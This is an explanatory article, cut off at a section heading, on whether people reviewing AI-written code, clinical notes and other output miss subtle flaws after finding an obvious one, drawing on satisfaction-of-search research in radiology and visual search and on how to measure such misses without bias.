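# Do human reviewers of AI output stop looking after the first flaw they find?

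## What human reviewers of AI output are asked to find

In human review of AI output, a person reads what an AI system has produced, such as a piece of software, a medical note or an answer to a question, before anyone relies on it. The reviewer looks for flaws, meaning anything wrong in the output that the reviewer should report, and one output can have several. Since the 1960s, radiologists have studied whether finding one abnormality in an image makes a reader more likely to miss another, an effect they call satisfaction of search. Researchers have rarely studied whether the same thing happens to people who review AI output.

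Suppose a company asks an AI coding agent (a program that writes and edits software largely on its own) for a web page where customers can download their invoices. The agent's code has an obvious bug and a security hole. The list of invoices leaves out the most recent one, and the page fetches whatever invoice number appears in the web address without checking that the invoice belongs to the logged-in customer, so anyone who changes the number can read another customer's invoice. A reviewer opens the page, notices the missing invoice within a minute, writes a comment and sends the code back without noticing the security hole. We can't tell from this one episode whether the reviewer would have been more likely to notice the hole if the list had worked, because the hole is harder to see than the bug and the reviewer might have missed it anyway.

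### Four kinds of review

Programmers usually propose a change to shared software as a pull request, a bundle of edits that a colleague reads before it joins the main code. The colleague comments on particular lines and gives a verdict. Reviewers should comment on every flaw that matters, but a single serious bug is enough reason to refuse the change. They seem more willing to refuse when the code is written by AI. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matched questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. When some doubt remained, 19.4% said they would block a human-written change and 43.9% an AI-written one. For AI-written code, 55.2% counted mentally working through the critical cases as sufficient evidence, compared with 28.5% for human-written code. These are survey answers, and reviewers may act differently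 in practice.

Red-teamers test whether a system will misbehave by writing prompts meant to provoke something its makers want to prevent, such as instructions for building a weapon. They then hand over the exchange in which they succeeded. One success proves that a safeguard can fail, but the people who must repair the system also need to know the other ways it can fail, because an attacker who finds one way blocked will try others. Red-teamers have no complete list of these failures, so they can't check whether they have found them all.

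Raters produce training data, often by choosing the better of two answers to the same prompt. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a model to give answers that people prefer. A rater may choose on the basis of one decisive flaw, and the data records only the preference, not whether the rater saw other flaws in the rejected answer. In some other tasks, raters are asked to mark every false sentence, so any they miss enter the data as sentences that a human accepted as true.

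Doctors, lawyers and other professionals approve AI drafts that go out under their own names, so they need to find every flaw that matters. Doctors ordinarily correct a draft without listing its flaws, but a pilot study in 2024 recorded them. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes 31 physicians who used an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, for 7,545 notes. The physicians filled in a form for 356 of these notes, checking for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations (invented content) and bias, and scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left in.

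*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) describes the New York court system's policy of June 2026, which offers judges a model rule for AI-assisted filings. Where a judge adopts the rule, whoever files a document must "carefully review" it and make sure that it cites no invented cases or statutes. The signature certifies that the review took place, but Williams points out that it does not show whether the review worked.

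### How much checking goes on

Most people who use AI informally say they check it too. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by Google and the Ad Council Research Institute of 1,503 people in the United States, matched to census figures for age, gender, race, region and income. One open question asked whether respondents check AI results, and why and how. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, while 24% said they check rarely or never. A quarter compared the output with other sources, often through a search engine. Reasons for not checking included trust in the tool, the low stakes of the task and the time checking would take.

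The answers date from May 2025, and people may overstate how careful they are. The answers also cover only whether someone starts to check, not how far the check goes. About 11% said that they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues worry that such people will skip the check when the output contains only errors that are hard to spot. But when an output contains both an obvious error and a subtle one, the obvious error could prompt a check that would not otherwise have happened. Finding one flaw might therefore help a reviewer find more.

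AI now writes a large part of the code there is to review. GitHub, where much of the world's software is developed, counted 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that began with an AI agent's first draft. That was over 40% of the month's total, up from 17% in March (EconoTimes, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests*, 2026). The share is higher at companies that build AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026). Google's figure was 25% in October 2024, and human developers review the code afterwards (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code*).

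How often humans review code written by AI agents is disputed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a count in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of human review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, looked only at pull requests that projects had accepted. They found that the unreviewed share fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near 14% by early 2026, about the same as for human-written changes. In 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who looked was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. The rate of independent review for AI code is below the rate for human-written code if that developer counts as the author, and above it if the developer counts as a reviewer.

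Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, the volume of code has grown while human review comments per line have fallen. This is compatible with the recovery that Agarwal and colleagues found, since a reviewer can open nearly every pull request and still say less about each. Fewer comments could mean that the code is cleaner or that reviewers stop sooner, and repository records alone are not enough to determine which.

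### Hits, false alarms and planted flaws

The basic measure of a reviewer's success is the hit rate, the share of the flaws present that the reviewer reports:

hit rate = flaws reported ÷ flaws present

Suppose a reviewer checks ten patches like the invoice page one, each with the same two flaws, and marks the missing invoice in all ten and the security hole in two. The reviewer has found 12 of the 20 flaws, an overall hit rate of 60%, but the rate is 100% for the missing invoice and 20% for the security hole.

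Much of the research on human checking of machines counts whole outputs instead of individual flaws. The usual measures, as Williams describes them, are how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. The imaginary reviewer sent back all ten faulty patches and so gets a perfect score, despite missing eight holes. Researchers have to count each flaw separately to learn what happens after the first one.

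A hit rate also means little without the false alarms, reports of a flaw where there is none, because a reviewer who objected to every line would score 100%. If a reviewer reports fewer real flaws after a first find, and fewer false ones too, they may still notice flaws as well as before but be less willing to report them. In free text or code, a count of false alarms per item is often more practical than a rate, because nobody can say how many places could have contained a flaw.

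The hit rate is hard to measure in everyday work because nobody knows how many flaws were present. Researchers can audit the output afterwards. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts of discharge notes, which found six omissions and one fabrication, a splint and a dressing that no one had applied. Six physicians had worked from the draft with the fabrication, and all but the least experienced removed the invented treatment. This hit rate of five out of six offers limited reassurance because it is based on one flaw.

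Experimenters can avoid this scarcity with planted flaws, which are known errors they insert into items so that they can count who misses them. They can plant as many as they need, choose how obvious each one is, and put two in the same item. However, an invented error may be cruder than the ones a model makes by itself. And if a reviewer reports a genuine flaw that the experimenters had not noticed, the report counts as a false alarm unless somebody goes back to check it.

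### Flaws that leave nothing to see

Williams calls flaws that are present in the text errors of commission, and calls missing content an error of omission. A made-up court case is an error of commission, and the reader can look up its name and citation. If the draft leaves out a binding precedent, the reader has nothing to look up. For such an error, Williams writes, "the only way to find it is to redo the work". The security hole in the invoice page is also an error of omission. Every line in the patch does what it appears to do, but a check is missing. To find the flaw, a reviewer needs some idea beforehand of what the code should contain.

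People can also disagree about whether an omission is a flaw. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* compares the six omissions from its audit with notes the same physicians had written by hand. In 21 of 36 handwritten notes, the physician had left out the same item, which suggests that most of these gaps mattered little. In *One note in three* (2026), a study of three AI scribes in clinical use, the checking panel confirmed 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. The hit rate for omissions therefore depends heavily on who decides what a complete note contains.

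Omissions are common enough to matter. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study of AI-written clinical notes by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians reviewed 12,999 sentences and found omissions at a rate of 3.45% and hallucinations at 1.47%. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who commented on AI summaries of patient charts complained of missing or confusing information more often than of invented content.

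*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. In this experiment, the one direct comparison on AI-written text, physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, somewhere between a quarter and a third of each. AI systems that judged clinical notes were markedly weak at catching omissions, though on a different task and different texts. Perhaps a physician reading a short message has a firm enough expectation of what it should say to notice a gap. That expectation may be weaker for a long patch or a legal brief. The physicians missed most of the planted errors of both kinds, so finding one error could have substantially lowered or raised their chances of finding others.

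### Stopping, missing and the cause

The question of whether reviewers stop looking after the first flaw they find combines three questions that can have different answers: whether the reviewer stops looking, whether the reviewer misses more flaws, and whether finding the first flaw causes the extra misses.

Stopping is a behaviour, so researchers can measure it by timing the review or recording how much of the patch the reviewer opened after spotting the missing invoice. Psychologists call it early termination when a person ends a search sooner because they have found something. Stopping early doesn't always cause a reviewer to miss a flaw, since the patch may have no second flaw or the reviewer may have already seen it. A reviewer can also miss a flaw without stopping early, by reading every remaining line, including the function that lacks the check, and not noticing the problem.

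To test whether reviewers miss more flaws after finding one, we have to compare hit rates. If a reviewer overlooks a security hole in a patch that also has a bug, we can't tell whether the bug contributed to the miss until we know how often reviewers overlook the same hole in a patch without the bug.

The cause is harder to establish, because patches with an obvious bug tend to differ from clean ones in other ways. They may be longer or more tangled, and the reviewer may reach them later in the day. Reviewers may also miss the security hole because they trust the machine too much (automation bias) or because such holes are rare. To separate these explanations from the effect of finding the obvious bug, an experimenter would make two copies of a patch with the security hole, break the list in only one, and give the copies to comparable reviewers.

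The remedy depends on why a reviewer missed a later flaw. A reviewer who stopped after finding the first flaw may only need to be told to carry on. That instruction does little for a reviewer who read to the end and still didn't see the other flaw. If finding the first flaw didn't cause the miss, the fault lies in the workload, the tools or the difficulty of the missed flaw.

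## Satisfaction of search and how it is measured

In 1962 W. J. Tuddenham suggested that radiologists who find one abnormality in an X-ray may stop searching because they feel satisfied that they know what the image means. M. J. Smith made a similar suggestion in a 1967 book on diagnostic error, and the name "satisfaction of search" comes from this idea. About 30 years passed before researchers tested the idea, according to a review by Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*.

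The term now refers to the extra misses, whatever causes them. The experiments that shaped how researchers measure them used images, not code or AI-written text.

### The same X-ray with and without a nodule

Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990), in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, ran the first laboratory test. They took chest X-rays with real abnormalities and made a copy of each, adding a simulated lung nodule (a small round spot) elsewhere in the image. They then compared how well radiologists detected the real abnormality in the two versions, ignoring any reports about the nodule.

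In this matched design, the two versions are identical except for the nodule. If radiologists detect the real abnormality less well in one version, the reason can't be that it was fainter there or that the patient's anatomy was more confusing.

The researchers measured accuracy with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which uses radiologists' ratings of how confident they are that something is wrong. The curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at each level of confidence, from certainty to faint suspicion. The area under the curve is 1 for perfect accuracy and 0.5 for guessing. The average area was significantly smaller when the nodule was present (p = 0.025).

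The experiment shows the effect of a second abnormality being present, which differs slightly from the effect of a radiologist finding it. Most radiology studies of this kind count every image, including those in which the reader never noticed the nodule. Adamo and colleagues point out that one abnormality might make another harder to detect even if the reader hasn't found the first, which they call a "mere presence effect". An obvious bug could do this in code, for instance by making the surrounding function harder to follow.

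### Letters on a screen

*Generalized "satisfaction of search"* (Fleck, Samei and Mitroff, 2010) was the first study to show the effect outside radiology. It reports ten experiments with untrained people. In the standard task, people search a screen of L-like shapes for Ts. There may be zero, one or two Ts, and some are darker and so easier to spot. The experimenters measure how much less often people find a faint T when there is also a dark T on the screen than when the faint T is alone. The size of this drop depended on how often each kind of target appeared, on time pressure and rewards, and on how many targets people expected.

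These searches are much easier to run than experiments with radiologists, and mouse clicks record which target a person found first. But Fleck and colleagues gave up two strengths of the X-ray experiment. They used different random layouts for one-target and two-target screens, and they didn't collect confidence ratings, so they could measure only hit rates.

Psychologists also began to call the effect a "subsequent search miss", to leave its cause open. The older name, "satisfaction of search", suggests that people stop because they are content with what they have found, and the evidence for that was mixed. The first find might instead tune people to similar targets (perceptual set) or use up attention they need for the next one (resource depletion). Many medical imaging researchers still use the older name.

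Under either name, measuring the effect requires a baseline from items with a single target. In *Great expectations*, an experiment on how instructions affect search, two groups found both targets on 56% and 53% of two-target screens, which was not a significant difference. The groups did differ significantly in subsequent search misses, because that measure also accounts for how often each group found a target that was alone.

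### A loss that isn't there

Many psychologists counted only the cases in which a person found the easy target first, since the question is what happens after that. This rule can produce an apparent loss even when there is no effect.

Suppose reviewers check 100 patches that each contain one subtle bug, and find it in 60. They then check 100 patches that contain the same subtle bug and an easy one. They find the easy bug every time and the subtle bug in 60 patches again, so the easy bug did not make them miss the subtle one more often. In 15 of those 60 patches, they notice the subtle bug first.

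An analyst who wants only the cases where the easy bug came first sets those 15 patches aside. In the remaining 85, reviewers found the subtle bug 45 times:

45 ÷ 85 = 53%

The hit rate for the subtle bug alone was 60%, so the analyst reports a loss of 7 percentage points.

The analyst was wrong to remove the 15 patches, because all of them were successes. The subtle bug was unusually easy to notice in those reviews, perhaps because the reviewer happened to start reading near it. Reviewers had the same kind of luck with some of the patches that had only the subtle bug, but the analyst kept those. Dividing the 45 by all 100 two-bug patches, which gives 45%, would be even worse, because it counts finding the subtle bug first as failing to find it.

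The false loss grows as reviewers notice the subtle bug first more often. If they had noticed it first in 30 patches, the calculation would give 30 of 70, or 43%. If they had always noticed the easy bug first, it would give the correct 60%. The false loss also depends on how hard the subtle bug is to find. If reviewers find it 90% of the time, and again notice the easy bug first in three-quarters of the cases where they find both, the false loss is about 3 points.

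### Correcting the calculation

Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses in dual target visual search*, keep the biased figure but change what they compare it with. They work out what that figure would be if finding one target made no difference to finding the other. For the two bugs, the formula is:

expected rate = (s × e × r) ÷ (s × e × r + e × (1 − s))

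Here *s* and *e* are the hit rates for the subtle bug and the easy bug when each appears alone. Among two-bug patches in which reviewers find both, *r* is the share in which they find the easy bug first. The numerator is the expected share of patches in which reviewers find the easy bug and then the subtle one. The denominator adds the expected share in which they find only the easy bug.

In the example, *s* is 0.60, *e* is 1 and *r* is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75:

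expected rate = 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.40) = 53%

The observed rate was also 53%, so the apparent loss of 7 points disappears.

The correction would not remove a real loss. Suppose reviewers had found the subtle bug in only 48 of the two-bug patches, again noticing it first in 15. The observed rate is then 33 of 85, or 39%, and comparing it with the original 60% suggests a loss of 21 points. The share *r* becomes 33 ÷ 48, which makes the expected rate 51%. The corrected loss is therefore 12 points, the same as the fall from 60 to 48 across all the patches.

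The hit rates in the formula have to come from items with one flaw, but the review by Adamo and colleagues describes the method as taking them from items with two. In the last example, that would replace 0.60 with 0.48 and make the expected rate 39%, the same as the observed rate. If reviewers always find the easy bug, that version of the formula shows no loss, however large the actual loss is.

Becker and colleagues also estimate *r* from trials with one target, because it may seem circular to take it from the same two-target trials that the formula is meant to evaluate. They pair every time a person took to find the easy target with every time the same person took to find the subtle one, and count how often the time for the easy target was shorter. The two methods gave similar results.

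### What survives the correction

Becker and colleagues first applied the formula to two of their own experiments, in which 59 students searched for a T and an O among other letter shapes. The usual calculation showed a significant loss for both letters in both experiments, but the corrected calculation showed no significant loss. The data were between 4.5 and 7.35 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

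They then analyzed data that Adamo, Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff had published in 2019, from 30 people searching for dark and faint Ts. For every screen with both, there was one with the same layout but only the dark T, and another with only the faint T. This time the effect remained. The table shows its size, calculated in four ways from the same data. Each *d* is the average loss divided by how much the loss varied from person to person.

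| Two-target screens counted | Comparison | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| The person found the dark T, before or after the faint one | All screens with only a faint T | 0.93 |
| The person found the dark T first | All screens with only a faint T | 1.63 |
| The person found the dark T first | Only the matching screens with a faint T | 1.50 |
| The person found the dark T first | Expected rate from the formula | 0.95 |

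Fleck and colleagues used the calculation that gives 0.93 in their 2010 work. To isolate what happens after a find, later researchers restricted it to screens where the dark T was found first, which raised the estimate to 1.63. The correction lowers it to 0.95, or to 0.79 when the order is inferred from search times on one-target screens.

Matching the layouts helped little, reducing the estimate only to 1.50. When the 2019 researchers dropped a two-target screen because the faint T was found first, they also dropped its one-target partner, hoping to remove an equally easy search. Becker and colleagues checked whether the same layouts were easy each time. If the layout determined which T was quicker to find, the faint T should have been quicker in about 29% of layouts both when the Ts appeared together and when they appeared separately. If the layout made no difference, the figure would be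 about 8%. It was 12%, so how quickly someone finds a target evidently depends mostly on things that change from one attempt to the next, such as where they happen to look first.

Discarding trials causes this problem, so a matched design that keeps them all avoids it. The 1990 X-ray experiment counted every image, whether or not the radiologist noticed the nodule. In a 1994 study of missed fractures, however, the same research group found a significant effect only after limiting the analysis to the 85% of cases in which readers had reported the distracting abnormality. Becker and colleagues suspect that bias entered here too. Another possibility is that an abnormality can't distract a reader who hasn't noticed it, which would make the limited analysis more sensitive.

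Most published papers give too little detail to correct their figures, so nobody knows how many of the reported effects would disappear. At least some are real. In experiments by Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (*Satisfaction of search*, August 2026), people who had found an easy face hidden in a forest scene went on to find 46.2% of the harder ones, significantly less than the 55.4% expected after correction.

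### Missing a flaw or declining to report it

A lower hit rate after a first find may also reflect a reluctance to report. A radiologist who has just reported a nodule might see a doubtful shadow near a rib and leave it out, though they would have reported it in an otherwise clean image.

Researchers can tell this reluctance from a real loss of detection by counting false alarms. In a Type I effect, the hit rate falls and false alarms stay the same, which means that people have become worse at telling abnormal from normal. In a Type II effect, hits and false alarms both fall because people have become more reluctant to report anything.

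*Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015) repeated the nodule experiment with digital images instead of film. Twenty radiologists read 64 chest X-rays twice, once with an added nodule and once without. Half of the X-rays also showed some other abnormality. The nodule did not measurably affect how accurately the radiologists detected the other abnormalities (p = 0.93), but it made them more reluctant to report those abnormalities (p < 0.001).

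Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography*, found the same pattern in 20 radiologists at or near the end of a working day. With the nodule present, the hit rate for other abnormalities fell from 39% to 33%, and the false-alarm rate fell from 10% to 5%. A standard measure of detection, *d*′, combines the two:

*d*′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

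The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. These rates give a *d*′ of about 1.0 without the nodule and 1.2 with it. The rates are midpoints across several levels of confidence, so the result is rough, but it shows no sign that the radiologists had become worse at detection. Krupinski's conference paper *Does fatigue have any impact on satisfaction of search?* also reports almost the same ROC area for chest images with the nodule (0.667) as without it (0.679).

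It isn't clear why the newer experiments differ from the older ones. Berbaum and colleagues reanalysed their early film studies and found both a real loss of accuracy and a reluctance to report. They had previously overlooked the reluctance. They suggest that changes in radiologists' training and practice may have altered the effect.

A radiologist can miss an abnormality by not seeing it, or by seeing it but leaving it out of the report because it seems doubtful. Both are misses for the patient, but searching harder wouldn't prevent the second kind. The letter experiments usually recorded only hits, so they can't separate the two. Becker's correction can't either, because it uses only hit rates.

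### Does experience protect the searcher?

*Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers* (Adamo, Roque and colleagues, 2023) tested whether training makes people less vulnerable to satisfaction of search, using computer-generated breast images. The participants were 34 people with experience of breast imaging, mostly radiologists and doctors training in radiology, and 42 undergraduates with none. The images contained up to two abnormalities, which could be masses (lumps) or calcifications (small mineral deposits). Each image with two abnormalities had matching versions with only one.

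Participants found 52.2% of the abnormalities that appeared alone, but only 29.6% of those that remained after they had found another. This gap of 22.6 points was nearly the same for undergraduates and the experienced group, but experience changed which abnormalities people missed. After finding one abnormality, undergraduates found 36.7% of second abnormalities of the same kind and 18.9% of those of a different kind. The experienced group found 29.4% and 29.8%, respectively.

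The gap of 22.6 points is probably too large, because the researchers relied on matched images to remove the selection bias, and some may remain. Becker's formula gives a rough estimate of how much. If both abnormalities in an image are equally easy to find, each will be found first about half the time. With a hit rate of 52.2% for single abnormalities, the expected rate for the second is then about 35%, even if finding the first has no effect. The observed rate was 29.6%, so the loss would be about 6 points. The true loss could be larger or smaller, since the abnormalities may not have been equally easy to find.

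False alarms were also less common in images with two abnormalities. Experienced participants clicked on a harmless spot in 34.1% of these images, compared with 51.4% of images with one abnormality. This could be Type II reluctance. But the participants knew that no image had more than two abnormalities, so those who had already marked two had no reason to click again.

The experiment may also understate what experts can do. Participants couldn't zoom in or adjust the contrast, and the experienced group was faster than the undergraduates but had no higher hit rate overall. The task may have made little use of their training, so we can't conclude that training fails to protect radiologists from satisfaction of search in their own work.

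### A valid test on AI output

A test on AI output could start with the two copies of the invoice patch from the previous section, one with only the security hole and one that also has the missing invoice. A third version, with only the missing invoice, would keep reviewers from learning that an obvious flaw always comes with a hidden one. Some other patches should have no planted flaw, so reviewers don't assume every patch has one. Each reviewer should see only one version of any patch, because someone who has found the security hole will remember it. Hollingworth and colleagues arranged their forest scenes this way.

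The versions must not differ in any other way that affects the search. This is harder to arrange in code than in an X-ray, where a nodule can sit in one lung without changing the other. If the bug in the invoice list stops the page from loading, reviewers who test the page by running it will never reach the security hole. They would miss it more often even if finding the bug had no effect on their attention or willingness to continue.

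The instructions should ask reviewers to report every flaw and give no hint of how many there are. A reviewer who only has to accept or reject the patch can reasonably stop after finding the missing invoice. The experimenter should also record when reviewers report each flaw, how confident they are and what false alarms they raise.

The main comparison should be between the hit rate for the security hole in patches that also have the missing invoice and the rate in patches that don't. It should include every patch with the hole, even those in which the reviewer noticed the hole first or never noticed the missing invoice. Becker and colleagues recommend this as the first check because it discards no hits. It can understate the effect of finding the missing invoice, since some reviewers won't have found it before they reach the hole. The experimenter can reduce this problem by choosing an easy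 flaw that nearly everyone notices at once.

Becker's formula can then estimate the loss among reviewers who found the easy flaw first. It assumes that, apart from any such loss, finding one flaw is independent of finding the other. That may not hold in code review, because a reviewer who reads one patch carefully and skims the next will tend to find both flaws in the first patch and neither in the second. This correlation could hide a real loss.

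The experiment would also have to be fairly large. If the easy flaw lowered the hit rate for the security hole from 60% to 48%, an experimenter would need about 270 reviews of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each reviewer checked 10 patches of each version, the experiment would need about 27 reviewers, or more if the easy flaw distracts some people much more than others.

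## Ending the search too early

Tuddenham and Smith suggested that radiologists stop searching once they find an abnormality. This assumes that a radiologist reads a chest X-ray to learn whether something is wrong with the patient. After finding one abnormality, the radiologist knows the answer, and further searching can't change it.

A code reviewer who only has to accept or reject the invoice patch can also stop after noticing the missing invoice. But a radiologist who has to report every abnormality must keep looking after finding the first. The explanation therefore assumes that people who should list everything behave as if they only had to judge each item good or bad.

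To test whether people stop searching after their first find, researchers have mostly timed them on medical images, photographs and screens of letters, not on code or AI-written text. If people do stop then, they should spend less time on images with two abnormalities than on images with one, because they are likely to find one of the two sooner.

### Equal reading times

Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991), in *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search*, timed ten observers as they read chest X-rays with and without an added nodule. A typical inspection lasted 46 seconds. On average, the observers found the nodule after 18 seconds and the real abnormality after 25. The nodule made them less accurate at detecting the real abnormalities, but they spent the same total time on images with two abnormalities, one or none. An observer who found the nodule at 18 seconds would typically have kept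 looking for about 28 more, so the observers do not seem to have stopped at the first find.

Later experiments gave similar results. In the 2015 repetition with digital X-rays, Berbaum and colleagues found that the nodule had no measurable effect on inspection time (p = 0.58). Fleck and colleagues also found similar total times for letter screens with one target and with two.

Eye-tracking gave another reason to doubt that radiologists miss abnormalities because they stop searching too early. In *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1998) recorded where 20 radiologists looked while they read ten chest X-rays. When the radiologists missed an abnormality, they had still looked at the area around it for an average of 7.80 seconds if the image had a nodule and 7.45 seconds if it didn't. A radiologist who had stopped before reaching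 the abnormality would have spent no time on it.

In his dissertation *Grabbing Your Attention*, Adamo (2016) describes an eye-tracking experiment that he, Cain and Mitroff published in 2013. After finding a first target, people nearly always looked at other items before they quit. This doesn't rule out early termination, because someone can look at a few more items and still stop well before the end. People had never looked directly at 55.2% of the second targets they missed.

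Ending the search early would cause people to miss a second target without ever looking at it, but it isn't the only possible cause of such misses. Adamo suggests that people whose memory is occupied by the first target may notice less in their peripheral vision, and so pass over the area that contains the second. The share of second-target misses in which people never looked at the target also depends heavily on the task. It was only 8% in a radiology experiment from 1995.

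### Less time for the rest of the image

Total reading time is a poor measure of how long people search, because it includes the time they spend on what they have found. Suppose a radiologist takes ten seconds to examine a nodule, decide what it is and report it, and spends ten seconds less on the rest of the image than if there had been no nodule. The total is the same, even though the search was shorter.

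A computed tomography (CT) scan makes it easier to tell the two apart, because it consists of many cross-sections, called slices, and researchers can measure the time a reader spends on each. Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues (2013), in *Satisfaction of Search from Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Computed Tomography*, asked 32 radiologists in training to read chest scans with and without added nodules. The trainees spent about 9 seconds longer on the slices where a nodule had been added, and about 12 seconds less on the other slices. Their total times did not differ significantly, so measuring only total time would have missed this change in how they searched.

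When nodules were present, the trainees missed more of the real abnormalities but also raised fewer false alarms, and the area under their ROC curve did not change. This is the Type II pattern, which usually suggests a reluctance to report. A shorter search could also produce it, because someone who never looks at part of a scan can't find an abnormality there or mistake a blood vessel for one. Berbaum and colleagues call the effect "induced visual neglect". However, they measured the shorter search on slices without any abnormality, so the times don't establish that the trainees hurried past the slices where they missed something.

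*Mechanism of Satisfaction of Search* (Samuel and colleagues, 1995) is often cited as evidence for early termination. The study tracked the eyes of eight radiologists reading chest images with simulated nodules and real abnormalities. The radiologists were worse at detecting the subtle nodules when the image also had a real abnormality, but the nodules did not make them worse at detecting the real abnormalities. They spent less time on images with more than one abnormality, as early termination predicts.

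The timing result is weak evidence, though, because the radiologists had at most 30 seconds for each image. Adamo and colleagues point out that they ran out of time on more than 80% of trials. Those trials all lasted 30 seconds, so the difference in average time must come from the small remainder. When time runs out, we also can't tell when the radiologist would have chosen to stop. And the radiologists had already looked at most of the nodules they missed, if only briefly when the image also had a real abnormality.

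Better evidence came from comparing people. In 2015, Adamo, Cain and Mitroff measured how long each person kept searching after finding a first target, in trials where the person gave up without finding a second. People who gave up sooner missed more second targets, even after the researchers controlled for scores on a separate test of sustained attention, so inattention alone doesn't explain the result. The people who gave up sooner may still have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about doing the task well.

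### Ghosts in the forest

Hollingworth and colleagues designed their August 2026 experiments to measure how long people search, excluding the time they spend on an item they have found. They blended semi-transparent faces, either happy or angry, into photographs of dense forest and jungle, whose clutter resembles that of breast tissue in an X-ray. Software compared each face with every part of the photograph, and the researchers put the harder-to-find face where the background closely resembled it and the easier one where the resemblance was weaker.

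Each of 36 scenes had three versions, one with both faces, one with only the easy face and one with only the faint face. Another 24 scenes had a single easy face or none. Sixty people aged 18 to 30 with no background in radiology did the task online. They knew that a scene could have no faces, one or two, and that they should try to finish all 60 scenes in half an hour. When they found a face, they clicked it, rated their confidence, said whether it was happy or angry and went back to searching. They clicked an X when they thought they had found everything. The researchers did not count the time spent answering questions as search time.

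Participants found the easy face in 95.0% of scenes, whether or not a faint one was also present. They found the faint face in 58.3% of scenes when it appeared alone, but in only 48.1% when the easy face was there too. This drop was still significant after Becker's correction. False alarms occurred in 4.6% of scenes with one face and 3.2% of scenes with two.

To see whether people stopped early, the researchers compared scenes in which the participant missed the faint face. They left out scenes in which the participant found both faces, because that person knew there were no more to find. Participants who had found nothing gave up after 16.5 seconds, while those who had found the easy face gave up after 12.8 seconds. They typically found the easy face within three or four seconds, then searched for about nine more. This fits the earlier eye-tracking result. People kept searching after finding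 something, but they quit sooner than if they had found nothing.

Whether 3.7 seconds is enough to explain a loss of 10 percentage points depends on how quickly people find faint faces. As a rough estimate, suppose that someone who hasn't yet found the faint face has the same chance of finding it in every second of searching. If they find 58.3% of the faces in 16.5 seconds, the share they should find in 12.8 seconds is:

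1 − (1 − 0.583)^(12.8 ÷ 16.5) = 49%

The observed rate was 48.1%, so the shorter search could account for nearly all of the loss. The assumption also implies that people who find a lone faint face take about 7 seconds on average, and the actual average was 7.65. But the estimate treats the two averages as if everyone stopped at those times. If people find fewer faces in the last few seconds of a search than in the first few, because they have already found the more noticeable ones, the shorter search would explain less of the loss.

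The researchers also measured how long each person kept searching after finding the easy face in scenes with no other face. Individual averages ranged from 2.4 to 21.2 seconds. People who searched longer found more of the faint faces in two-face scenes (r = 0.54), as expected, since longer searches should turn up more faces of any kind. More usefully, they also showed a smaller drop in finding faint faces when an easy face was present (r = −0.32, p = 0.014).

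A correlation of −0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between people. The true relationship may be stronger, because each person's loss was measured roughly, from just 12 scenes of each version. But because participants chose when to stop, the correlation can't show that making an impatient person search longer would reduce their loss.

Eighteen radiologists, about half of them still in training, did a half-length version of the task at a congress in Vienna in 2023. The table compares them with the lay participants.

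| | 60 lay people | 18 radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Faint faces found when alone | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Faint faces found when an easy face was also present | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Time before giving up, nothing found | 16.5 s | 31.9 s |
| Time before giving up, easy face found | 12.8 s | 21.2 s |

The radiologists' time of 21.2 seconds includes the time they took to report the easy face, which a programming error prevented the researchers from subtracting. Lay people took 3.8 seconds to report an easy face. If the radiologists took about as long, they searched for roughly 17.5 seconds, and the gap in search time is wider than the table shows.

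The radiologists' loss of 18.5 points looks larger than the lay people's, but the sample is too small for a reliable comparison. Hollingworth and colleagues had calculated that they needed 40 participants, and each radiologist saw only six scenes of each version. The radiologists may also have felt more hurried. Both groups had an average of 30 seconds per scene, of which the radiologists used 26.9 and the lay people 18.6. Time pressure could therefore have contributed to the radiologists' early stopping, but it is less likely to explain the lay people's.

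Searching a forest for faces also differs from radiologists' usual work, in which they know what tends to occur together and follow habits of inspection that may keep them searching after they find something. The experiment suggests that their training doesn't prevent them from stopping too early in an unfamiliar search, but it doesn't establish how often they do so when reading X-rays.

### Expecting a second target

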